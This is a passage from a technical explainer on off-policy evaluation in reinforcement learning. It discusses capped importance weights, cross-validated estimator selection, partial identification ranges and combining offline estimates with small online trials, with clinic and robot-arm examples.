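$$\hat{J} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[\hat{Q}(s,\pi)] + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)T}\sum_t \min(\hat{w}(s_t),\tau)\,\rho_t\,u_t.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the target policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's, and $u_t$ is the temporal-difference error of $\hat{Q}$, meaning the reward plus the discounted next value, minus the value at the recorded pair. The first term is the estimate from the Q-function, and the second uses the weighted records to correct it. If the Q-function is exactly right, the correction averages zero and capping causes no bias. Otherwise, capping leaves part of the error uncorrected at long queue lengths. For the queue, the trade-off is:

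| Cap on the ratio | Second moment of the capped ratio | Share of the target policy's visits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 13% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 26 | 1.5% |
| none | infinite | 0 |

The best cap depends on how quickly large ratios become rare. Mehrabi and Wager assume that the probability of a ratio above $y$ falls at least as fast as $y^{-(1+\delta)}$. If $\delta$ is greater than 1, the second moment is finite and the mean squared error falls as $1/T$, as it does with bounded ratios. If $\delta$ is less than 1, a cap of about $T^{1/(1+\delta)}$ gives a mean squared error of about $T^{-2\delta/(1+\delta)}$, provided the estimates of the Q-function and the ratio are good enough. For the queue, $\delta$ is about 0.47, so halving the typical error takes 8.6 times as many records, compared with four times as many when the ratios are bounded.

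Capping does not make up for actions missing from the data. The theory still requires a limit on the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, so the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy takes. Even then, the error can shrink slowly as records are added. Suppose no action is more than twice as likely under the target policy, and the influence of the starting state fades by a factor of $e$ every five steps. Under the guarantee for the long-run average reward, halving the error then takes 22 times as many records. This rate matches a lower bound that Hu and Wager proved in 2023, so no estimator can improve on it for all such problems.

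### Does cross-validation avoid the coverage limit?

A team still has to choose the cap. Supervised learning uses cross-validation for such choices, and *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) adapts it to one-step decisions. The method repeatedly splits the records into two parts. It runs the candidate estimator on one part and estimates the same policy's value on the other with a validator, either importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator. Each split gives more records to the noisier of the two estimators. The candidate's score is the average squared difference between the two estimates plus one standard deviation of those squared differences across splits, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

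The tests used nine classification datasets, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. In tuning seven estimators, cross-validation often matched the settings recommended by theory. When used to choose the estimator and its settings together, cross-validation had about a tenth of the mean squared error of PAS-IF, a competing method.

Repeatedly splitting the dataset does not remove the coverage limit, because the reference value comes from the same records. An importance-sampling validator's average over many splits equals its value on the full dataset. More splits therefore reduce the noise from splitting, but they don't correct an error in the full-dataset value.

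If the logged data lack an action that the target policy takes, the validator is also biased. Suppose the target policy takes an unlogged action 10% of the time and that action always earns 1, while its other actions earn 0.5 on average. The true value is 0.55, but the validator's importance-sampling estimate converges to 0.45. With enough data, cross-validation would select an estimator that returns 0.45 over one that correctly returns 0.55. In experiments by Cief and colleagues, biased validators also tended to favour estimators with similar biases. Their logging policies gave every action a positive probability, so the experiments did not test missing actions.

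They leave sequential decisions for future work. In that setting, an importance-sampling validator would again have to multiply the weights across decisions, and the product can reach $10^{20}$ over 20 weeks at the clinic.

### Reporting a range

Partial identification reports every value that the data and stated assumptions allow. For single decisions, Khan and colleagues compute the ends of this range with two linear programs, which have a simple closed-form solution. If $\bar{y}_i$ is the average outcome for patients of type $x_i$, and averages change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average for an unobserved type $x$ lies between

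$$\max_i\left(\bar{y}_i - L\,|x - x_i|\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_i\left(\bar{y}_i + L\,|x - x_i|\right).$$

In the earlier example, the clinic had treated only patients up to age 60, and 70% of them recovered. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, the average rate for ages 60 to 80 is between 60% and 80%. If another hospital has treated 80-year-olds and 60% of them recovered, that range narrows to between 61% and 69%. The formula also shows which new records would narrow the range most. In two partly simulated studies, Khan and colleagues obtained valid ranges that were narrower than those obtained without a smoothness assumption.

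With many decisions in a row, the range can widen quickly. Suppose the data determine everything until the target policy first reaches an unrecorded pair, at step $T$, and nothing afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range for the return is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the policy has a 1% chance of reaching such a pair at each step, the width is about 0.9 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but about 50 out of 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The range is narrower if the policy soon returns to familiar states, or if smoothness also limits the unknown values.

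A wide range of possible returns may still be enough to choose between two policies. If the current policy returns 30 and the new one returns between 35 and 85, the new one is better. If the range starts at 20 instead, the records are not enough to determine which is better without a further assumption.

### Running a few trials

Running the target policy avoids the coverage problem because the policy produces its own data. Its average return differs by 10 between the two environments that produce identical logged data. If one episode's return has a standard deviation of 20, about 44 episodes are enough to identify the environment with 95% probability, whereas no number of logged records would be enough.

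Testing hundreds of candidate policies equally takes many trials. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines OPE estimates with trial results, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy. Suppose an OPE estimate is 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and four trials average 60. If a single trial has a standard deviation of 20, the average of four has a standard deviation of 10, so the two sources get equal weight and the combined estimate is 70. The method also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar returns, so each trial updates the estimates for similar policies. It then tests the policy with the highest upper confidence bound.

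On four simulated robot-arm tasks, this method more than halved the loss from choosing a policy by OPE alone within 100 episodes. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference. Testing all policies equally, without OPE estimates, did worse than OPE alone at the budgets tested. But with the least accurate OPE methods, including importance sampling, the combined method did worse than ignoring OPE. The similarity measure also depends on coverage because it compares policies' actions only in recorded states, so it can miss differences in how they behave elsewhere.

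Trials can also improve the policies. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) divide a fixed budget between testing candidates and training them further. They start with 16 policies and repeatedly choose one to train for 4,000 steps and test for 1,000. They forecast each policy's performance by fitting a straight line to its recent results, and favour policies that have a realistic chance of beating the best result so far.

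They tested it on simulated control tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy any allocation could have produced. With a million steps, the average scores were:

| Use of the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose the pretrained policy with the highest estimated value, no further training | 28.6 |
| Train one randomly chosen policy | 64.3 |
| Train all 16 equally | 63.1 |
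| Choose actively which to train | 82.3 |

In these tasks, further training helped more than choosing well from the original list. However, the budget was as large as many of the offline datasets, and few hospitals could provide that much. The method also did poorly on tasks such as Swimmer and Ant, where policies can go a long time without improving and the budget may run out before any of them does.

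A good offline Q-function does not always reduce the number of trials needed. In *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, Li and Zhang (2026) construct problems in which the pretrained function is close to the optimal one everywhere, but finding a nearly optimal policy takes as many episodes as learning from scratch, up to constant factors. This happens when the desired accuracy is finer than the pretrained function's error. They prove that fewer episodes can be enough if the function is either exactly right or clearly wrong at each state-action pair. Their lower bound applies to learning a new policy, so it does not rule out comparing a short list of policies with a few trials.

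Small trials provide little evidence about rare harms. If 300 patients complete a trial without a serious complication, the true rate of such complications could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller stops a robot before a bad policy does damage, but a clinic may have no equivalent safeguard.
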